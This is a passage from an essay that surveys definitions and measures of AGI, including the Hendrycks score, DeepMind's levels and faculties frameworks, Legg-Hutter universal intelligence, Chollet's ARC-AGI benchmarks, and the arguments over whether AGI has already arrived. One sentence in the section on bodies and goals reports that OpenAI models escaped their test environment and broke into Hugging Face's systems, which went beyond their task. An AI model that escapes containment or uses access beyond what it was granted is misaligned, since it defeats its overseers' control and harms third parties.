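| GPT-5 as published | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30 | 60 | 54 | 30 |

The arithmetic mean gives the first two systems the same score, although one is good at everything and the other cannot form a lasting memory. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum reflects only the weakest ability. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that a high total can hide a serious weakness. They describe a system with a score of 90 per cent and no memory storage as having "a form of 'amnesia'", and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

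The objection affects how the score measures progress more than it affects the definition. A system reaches an arithmetic mean of 100 only by scoring 100 on every ability, in which case the other two measures are also 100. All three measures therefore classify the same systems as AGI, but they differ in how close they place the rest. However, people who use the score often relax the threshold. Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Such a model could get little more than half marks for memory storage, the one area where Khoja and Hiscott think a breakthrough is still necessary.

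Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{s_1^{\,p}+\dots+s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

*M*ₚ is the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores lower even more, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5's from 58 (one point above the published total) to 24 per cent.

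Fourati's results for GPT-5 depend heavily on a technical detail. He replaces a zero score with a tiny positive number so that the geometric mean is not zero, and gets a mean of 16 per cent, which corresponds to a floor of one millionth of full marks. A floor of 1 per cent would give about 39 per cent, and no floor would give 0. No memory test could distinguish between these floors and a score of zero. Fourati also argues that 24 per cent is more realistic because it is closer to the 18 per cent that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities are not on the same scale.

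*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and takes a system's worst result in each family. To reach a given level, the system must meet a threshold in every family, so a strong result on one test cannot make up for a weak result on another. However, the level that the paper labels AGI requires sustained self-improvement without human help, which is not an ordinary standard for human ability.

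Strict scoring rules can also give absurd results. Someone deaf from birth would score close to zero on auditory processing, so taking the minimum score would put that person's general intelligence at about zero. Someone who could not form new memories would also have one score of zero, but would need constant help. The arithmetic mean gives both people about 90 and the minimum gives both about 0, because neither formula accounts for how much the rest of the mind depends on the missing ability. This is a good reason to prefer the profile of scores to any single number.

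### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Two years earlier, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) had proposed a scale for AGI rather than a single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, compared nine existing definitions and built a grid with two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well.

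| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowd work done by people |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
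| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues think most earlier definitions, including Legg's, best match Competent AGI. They place OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at Virtuoso.

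A general system's level is the highest it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks, and "most" is as imprecise here as it is in the charter. Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, at the 50th on 25, and like an unskilled person on 15. If "most" means more than half, the system is Virtuoso AGI. If it means 80 per cent, the system is Competent, and if it means 90 per cent, it is Emerging. Morris and colleagues expect the right proportion to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They do not set the proportion or supply the benchmark. Scientific American also pointed to these gaps, and Meredith Ringel Morris told the magazine that choosing the right tasks was still "an active area of research".

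The scheme measures only what a system can do, so a system does not have to think or understand like a human, or be conscious. Morris and colleagues consider this practical because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness but can check whether a program translates a contract correctly. Physical skills add to a system's generality but are not required. But a system must be able to learn new skills and ask for help when it needs it, because nobody can prepare it in advance for every task.

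They also judge a system by its potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so legal and social obstacles to its use do not affect its level. But a system's potential can be hard to separate from its users' skill. In 2023 they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write instructions good enough to get its best work. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, so an AGI might work alone or serve as a tool under close human control. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, makes autonomy part of the definition.

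### DeepMind's 2026 framework

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included Morris and Legg, proposed a way to fill some of the gaps in the levels framework. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list overlaps with the CHC list, but it has separate categories for learning and metacognition and none for mathematics. They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

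Burnell and colleagues' protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions so that the system cannot have seen the answers, and an independent party audits the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might, for example, beat 95 per cent of people at reasoning but only 20 per cent at learning. The protocol does not combine these scores into a total, which could hide the low one. In Burnell and colleagues' view, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real tasks.

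Burnell and colleagues illustrate the framework with hypothetical AI systems because some of the necessary tests do not exist. They found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, though many good tests of other faculties are already public. DeepMind launched a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle to create some of the missing tests.

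The two frameworks differ in how they treat tools. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search and long context windows as ways of disguising a poor memory. A person who keeps a diary doesn't have a better memory, but may be just as reliable at keeping appointments as someone who does. The choice of what to include can change a result. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, with a standard harness, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a history test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet. At a minimum, they require that the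 people in the comparison get the same tools.

### Are human tests valid for machines?

An intelligence test can be short because human abilities are correlated. A person's score on Raven's matrices predicts, imperfectly, how that person will do on many other tests. A machine with the same score may have none of those other abilities. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine that passes the bar exam or a similar test cannot necessarily do what a person with the same score could do. The machine may have seen similar questions in training. Morris and colleagues warned that researchers must check whether psychological tests suit computers before relying on them.

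Hendrycks and his co-authors partly address this by testing many narrow abilities directly instead of inferring most of them from a few. Even so, a test may measure something different in a machine than in a person. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. Most people see the pictures easily, so their scores reflect reasoning, but these models' scores on the image version also depended on how well they could interpret images. Giving the test in both forms reveals this effect.

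Factor analysis identifies abilities from the ways in which people *differ*, so even a century of test results can't reveal an ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree, however important it is. Machines may lack such abilities. The CHC evidence is therefore a good reason to include the abilities on the list, but a much weaker reason to think the list is complete. Some psychologists also doubt the theory as an account of human intelligence. Gary Lupyan argues that intelligence tests capture current cultural values and conditions, and Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She points out that abilities can conflict, since the flexibility that makes young children fast learners also makes them poor planners. If Gopnik is right that there is no general intelligence, or *g*, a profile of separate abilities still describes what a system can do,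 but combining them into a single total is no longer meaningful.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) usefully distinguishes CHC theory, which psychologists developed for other purposes, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the scores for AI. Those decisions are discretionary, and anyone who uses them to claim that AGI has or has not been achieved should disclose them.

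### The case for equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally because they want to reward breadth and do not know which abilities matter most in a machine. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, predicts people's performance on other tests well, but may not do so for AI. These reasons are fair, but the weight each ability gets depends on how the list is divided. Long-term memory gets 20 per cent of the total because storage and retrieval are separate entries. If they were one entry, as on McGrew's list, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 61 per cent.

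If knowledge, literacy and mathematics were worth 20 per cent each, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74 per cent. If those three were worth only 5 per cent each, it would score 48.5. So the claim that GPT-5 was "roughly halfway" to AGI depends on the weights. GPT-5 would still score higher than GPT-4 under any weights that gave some value to the abilities on which it improved, because it matched or beat GPT-4 on all ten.

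### Does breadth predict useful work?

A system with a high AGI score may still be unable to do a job. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that they measure human-level cognition and that their score does not directly predict automation. GPT-5 had more than half the points when the best agents failed almost every freelance project in the Remote Labor Index. Finishing a project usually takes several abilities at once, so one weakness can spoil work that is otherwise good. Agents have since done far better on the index, but nobody has published AGI scores for the newer models, so it is not known whether those scores rose too.

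Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect a connection between the ten faculties and performance on real work. A system that plans badly should struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding should struggle with clients. They add that researchers have yet to demonstrate these links. Researchers could test many models on both the faculties and real assignments, and see which weaknesses go with failure. Poor metacognition is a plausible candidate, given how badly models judged their own work in Epoch AI's tests. The Hendrycks definition has no separate score for judging one's own work, although its test for invented facts partly covers this ability. A system could therefore score 100 per cent and still hand in a poor first draft that it had wrongly judged to be finished.

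## AGI defined by the ability to learn new things

The definitions so far mostly measure what a system can already do. Others are based on how well it handles tasks that are new to it.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", developed the most ambitious of these definitions with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal statement: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, and each response includes a numerical reward. The reward makes it unnecessary to explain the goal in words, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick. The formal version is:

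$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and Υ(π), "upsilon of pi", is its universal intelligence. Each μ is an environment in *E*, the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The weight 2^(−*K*) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count most.

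The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter note that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers, but its next value is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

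Suppose there are only three environments, with made-up complexities, and two agents. One agent is a chess computer that can do nothing else, and the other is a simple program that learns which actions earn rewards.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Chess computer's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternating between the buttons pays | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
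| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess computer scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.128, which is roughly 130 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue would score lower than a simple program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every possible environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

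Nobody can calculate a real agent's score. Finding *K* requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones. The sum also has infinitely many terms. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore proposes a practical test that approximates the score.

The score also depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer whose programs determine *K*. A different machine could have chess built in, so that the one-bit program "0" produces chess and every other program needs an extra "1" at the front. The complexities then become 4, 6 and 1 bits. The chess computer now scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.064, reversing their ranking. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine alters any *K* by at most a fixed amount, which is small for reasonable machines. A few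 bits make little difference to a description a million bits long, but they matter a lot here because the formula gives most of its weight to environments with very short descriptions.

The preference for simplicity can be disputed even when people agree on the machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who wants an AI to run a hospital has little reason to care most about how it performs in the environments that are shortest to describe.

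### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the idea of one absolute scale of intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is general only in the way that human fitness is. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, but cannot survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concluded that researchers should measure machines on the range of tasks that matter to humans, rather than aim for "universal" intelligence.

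His second complaint concerns skill. A developer who knows the task in advance can buy almost any level of skill, either by programming in the answers or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of three things: what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it needed, and how far the new situations differed from those it practised on. He calls the last of these generalization difficulty, and defines it as:

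$$GD=\frac{H(\text{solution}\mid\text{training solution})}{H(\text{solution})}$$

*H* is the length of the shortest program, the same quantity that Legg and Hutter call *K*. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that does well on the final test. The numerator is the length of the program needed to produce that test program from the shortest program that was perfect in training. If the denominator is 1,000 bits and the numerator is 300, the difficulty is 0.3. If the training program passes the test unchanged, the difficulty is zero and the task required no generalization.

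*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises Chollet's measure as a ratio, with the speed of learning on top and the knowledge and experience it required underneath. A simplified version is:

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Suppose two systems both solve 90 per cent of a new kind of puzzle, but the first trained on three million examples and the second on three. They get the same mark on a test of skill. Suppose also, in arbitrary units of relevant information, that each started with 20 units of prior knowledge, and that the first gained 980 units from its examples and the second 10. Little in the test is new to the first system after so many examples, so the test's difficulty is 0.05 for the first system and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying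 the share of puzzles solved by the difficulty, then dividing by total information, gives the first system a score of 0.9 × 0.05 / 1,000, or 0.000045, and the second a score of 0.9 × 0.5 / 30, or 0.015, which is about 330 times as high.

Nobody can calculate this exactly either, because *H*, like *K*, is uncomputable. Chollet meant it as a definition that researchers could use to design a test, not as the only correct one.

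### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. To be fair to both people and machines, its puzzles assume only the knowledge that psychologists think humans are born with. This includes small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles use no language, no learned symbols such as arrows, and no games that people may have practised.

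In version 1 (2019), the solver usually sees about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule, such as "keep only the largest shape", turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and draw the result. Version 2 (2025) keeps the format but has over 1,000 harder puzzles, each with its own rule. AI Engineer reports that the organisers tested more than 400 people in San Diego to confirm that humans could solve every puzzle, though not everyone necessarily solved them all.

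Version 3 replaced the puzzles with games. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, describes hundreds of hand-built, turn-based environments with no instructions, rules or stated goals. At each turn the player receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out what the game is about by trying things. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A system gets 100 per cent only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline.

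| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Above 95% | Every puzzle solvable by people | Every game solvable by people |
| Early AI scores | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 0.51% (March 2026) |
| Best score, late 2026 | 98.5% (several models) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 100% (GPT-6.2), or 81.2% under stricter conditions (Claude Fable 5.2) |

### What Chollet concluded as each version fell

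*ARC-AGI-2* reports that the best scores on version 1 of the benchmark were still about 34 per cent in early 2024, even though developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Chollet took this as evidence that bigger models memorised more without becoming better at unfamiliar problems.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet, in a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, called it "a surprising and important step-function increase" and said that all intuitions about AI would need updating. The next month he wrote, more guardedly, that passing version 1 showed that a system had *some* fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but showed very little about how close it was to a human. ARC Prize had also acknowledged that many of the puzzles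 could be solved by brute-force methods and carried little information about general intelligence.

The cost of solving a puzzle fell quickly. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), it dropped from $4,500 to $12 in one year, though the paper's starting figure, for o3, is higher than the one Science News gave. The ARC Prize competition limits computing power, and its 2025 winner scored 24 per cent on version 2 at $0.20 a puzzle. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25 per cent, using a system that runs offline. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the limit for competition entries as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each.

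Scores on version 2 may still partly reflect prior training. Chollet and his colleagues argued in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that models still reason well mainly where their training gave them relevant knowledge, and that this had created new forms of contamination. A model may never have seen a given puzzle but still have trained on many like it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. Such a system works out each new rule from about three examples, but only after extensive training on that kind of puzzle. Under Chollet's definition, this training counts against the system, but the leaderboard percentage is not adjusted for it, and the cost per puzzle covers only the computing used to answer.

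The games in version 3 were meant to be harder to prepare for. Around the time of their release in March 2026, Chollet said that rapid gains on them would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. The best official score rose from 7.78 per cent in early July to 30.16 per cent later that month. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent, or 62.7 per cent under stricter conditions. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought his AGI forecast forward.

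ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless states that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike most of life, the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. The critic Gary Marcus agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he was impressed that the model built explicit rules for each game, but said that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and expected trouble with open-ended tasks.

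ARC Prize had said at the launch of version 3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, though releasing new versions could look like changing the standard for AGI, particularly as a fourth, on inventing new ideas, is due in early 2027. It uses each benchmark to look for a remaining gap between machines and people. A low score can therefore show that AGI has not arrived, but the weakness of the approach is that no single score can confirm AGI, because a high one shows only that this gap has closed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

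### Efficient in what?

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire *any* skill a human can, as *efficiently* as a human can", but doesn't specify which resources a system should use efficiently. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, so by that measure it learns these games faster than people. The run in which it scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 in total. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. That estimate excludes the wages a person would be paid, but the brain still uses far less energy than Astra.

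More reasoning can lower the total cost. With the stricter setup, Astra cost $48,090 at medium effort and scored 38.6 per cent. At maximum effort it cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 per cent, because better plans needed fewer moves.

### The fast learner and the walking encyclopedia

Small programs show how little a system's ability to learn can depend on its knowledge. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for the simplest rule that fits each puzzle. It solves 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC's second version at $0.000035 each, with no knowledge of history, law or French. GPT-4.5 had extensive knowledge of all three, but The Decoder reports that it scored only about 10 per cent on ARC, apparently on the easier first version.

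Suppose an office has 100 kinds of task. The Encyclopedia, a system that knows almost everything but learns very slowly, can do 95 of them on its first day and never learns the other five. The Apprentice can do none at first but learns one a day, so it catches up on day 95 and can do everything by day 100. If the office keeps replacing old tasks with new ones, the Encyclopedia becomes less useful while the Apprentice keeps up.

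A definition based on work ranks the Encyclopedia higher on day one, while Chollet's ranks the Apprentice higher. Ordinary usage partly supports Chollet's definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that people more often call children gifted for learning fast than for being "walking encyclopedias". Legg and Hutter consider the similar case of a child and an adult, and think the disagreement is about whether an agent must do a task immediately, after some practice, or only eventually.

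Still, what a system already knows also matters. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. An experienced surgeon learns a new operation faster than a clever teenager does, largely because of what she already knows. Chollet's measure discounts that advantage to isolate her ability to learn, which is useful to a researcher comparing designs, but a patient would want the surgeon regardless of where her advantage came from. Someone forecasting the effects of AI also has reason to count existing knowledge, unless so much of the work is new that this knowledge soon goes out of date.

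### Learning that ends with the conversation

The Apprentice wins only because it keeps what it learns. Today's language models can pick up an invented rule from three examples and apply it correctly for the rest of a conversation. But their weights, the numbers fixed by training, don't change, so a new conversation starts without the rule unless some software has saved it. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage under the Hendrycks definition.

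Results on version 3 of ARC-AGI show how much memory matters even within a single game. Under the standard conditions, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with those two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first. The gap between the two setups has narrowed for some newer models but remains large. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 per cent with its reasoning preserved and 70.3 per cent without.

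None of this tests whether a system retains what it learned after the game ends. Chollet assumed for simplicity that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, so forgetting everything between tasks does not lower its measured intelligence. He noted that the definition could be extended to lifelong learning, which is closer to how animals learn. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes what a system has already acquired from how fast it is acquiring more. By that account, a model that has stopped learning currently has zero learning efficiency but nonzero intelligence.

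Whether a model learns during a conversation depends on what counts as part of the system. If the record of the conversation counts, the model learns and later loses what it learned, but if only the weights count, it never learned anything. Saved notes reduce the loss, though the model has to find and reread them each time, and much of what makes an experienced worker quick is hard to write down. One test would be to have a model play an unfamiliar game on Monday and again on Tuesday, with whatever memory its owner normally provides. A person would need fewer moves the second time. A model that needed just as many would have shown that it can work out a game, but not that it had acquired a skill the way an employee does.

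## Whether AGI already exists, and whether the term is useful

Some researchers think that AGI already exists, and in 2026 the leaders of two large technology companies said so too. Others want to abandon the term.

### The argument that AGI is already here

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, argued that the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals were general in five ways. The models covered almost any topic, did many kinds of task, could handle images and sound as well as text, worked in dozens of languages, and could take on a new task from a description or a few examples. They thought the last ability was especially important because it lets people use a model for tasks its designers never imagined. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could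 be programmed for general purposes.

Their claim was more about the range of tasks the models could do than how well they did them. They conceded that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases, and that passing a law exam did not make a model a lawyer. DeepMind's levels framework similarly graded ChatGPT that year as Emerging AGI, the lowest of its general levels. Marcus (2023) replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that the essay was one of a long line of premature claims. In the 1960s, for example, Minsky apparently thought computer vision could be solved in one summer. Past false alarms are a reason for caution, but they do not show what the models of 2023 lacked.

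Four academics made a fuller case in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and they called their comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Their argument has five steps:

1. General intelligence means having enough breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance in each), with humans as the standard example.
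2. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody is perfect or an expert in everything. A machine therefore doesn't have to be either.
3. People judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, so behaviour should count as evidence for machines too.
4. Large language models behave with the necessary breadth and depth.
5. The things they lack, such as a body and goals of their own, are not part of general intelligence.

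Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, sorts the evidence for breadth and depth into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The middle tier requires expert work, such as gold-medal performance in an olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a fair candidate for the third.

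### Which human is the standard?

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes a comment that informally defines general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". That could mean the tasks one person can do or the tasks all people can do between them. Nobody is an expert in everything, which excuses some of the gaps in a machine's abilities but not all of them.

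Suppose there are 100 mental tasks. Nearly every adult can do 20 of them, such as remembering what happened at yesterday's meeting. The other 80 are specialised, and each adult has mastered five. A machine can do 70 of the specialised tasks but only 12 of the ordinary ones. Its total is 82, against 25 for a typical person, and Chen and colleagues could reasonably call that general intelligence. Its ten specialised failures are excusable because no person has mastered every specialty either. But that doesn't excuse its failure at eight things nearly everyone can do, which an employer would soon notice.

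### From behaviour to intelligence

Much of the criticism is about whether intelligent behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent. At Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin revived an old objection to the Turing test. A table that listed a good reply to every possible typed conversation would pass the test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin uses it only to show that something unintelligent can give good answers. He adds that we know a person's answers come from a human brain and a computer's do not, so he thinks it is sound reasoning, not bias, to draw different conclusions from the same answers.

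In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that engineers already know how language models work. On this view, training to predict text explains what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. That conclusion does not seem to follow, because the training method explains how a model's abilities arose, much as evolution explains how brains arose, but neither explains how a model or a brain finds a particular proof. Bergen says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the abilities emerged. By Vannacci's standard, there would also be no need to suppose that people are intelligent if neuroscience one day explained their behaviour completely, yet such an explanation would not make them less intelligent.

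The charge of circularity is harder to answer. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers design language models to produce the same signs of thought that the comment accepts as evidence. This seriously weakens the evidence from conversation. It matters less for work that anyone can check, and Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. A computer-checked proof is correct whatever produced it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already suggested that if a system can pass a test without deserving to, researchers should improve the test instead of prescribing how engineers must build the system.

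People and language models can give similar answers but judge in different ways. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe an experiment in which both rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings, even when the input pointed out the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues excuse the models' invented facts because people have false memories too. The experiment weakens this argument, because people seem to have a better idea of when they might be wrong. Epoch AI later found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that they still judge their own work badly.

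Other parts of the reply are less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount AI's solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. That objection would not apply to the Riemann hypothesis. They also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations. But the term's history is more mixed, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing human brains in industrial and military operations.

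### Bodies, goals and memory

Chen and colleagues argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story replied at Daily Nous that such an alien might be intelligent without meeting their definition of AGI, because controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that humans do. He also found it puzzling that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human abilities but call it "an anthropocentric bias" to require one of those abilities.

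Another commenter, Will Conner, pointed out that Hawking did have a body. He thinks the serious objection is that general intelligence requires a system to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which doesn't require a *human* body. This objection is stronger against a chatbot than against recent agents, which get feedback from the software they operate. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can lay out a circuit board and build a 3D city in ordinary design programs (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

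On autonomy, the comment compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be wise even though it spoke only when consulted. Conner thinks this fails to answer people who believe that general intelligence includes forming and pursuing new goals in new situations. The comparison also fits agents less well than chatbots. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the closed environment in which the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, neither of which was the task they had been given.

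Children also learn concepts from far fewer examples than language models need. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of skill at chess, but anyone who accepts Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, will think the reply leaves out what matters.

David Duffy, also at Daily Nous, compared models that cannot recall earlier conversations to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. He thinks people with such deficits can still be generally intelligent. This is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of intelligence, but someone who forgets each day's work would struggle in most jobs. Lasting memory may therefore be necessary for AGI defined by the ability to do jobs, though not for AGI in Duffy's sense.

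### Company leaders who say AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves. News reports applied two different definitions of AGI to his claim. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) used "generally smarter than humans", while *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) used the definition in OpenAI's charter. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which gives nobody a way to check his claim. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

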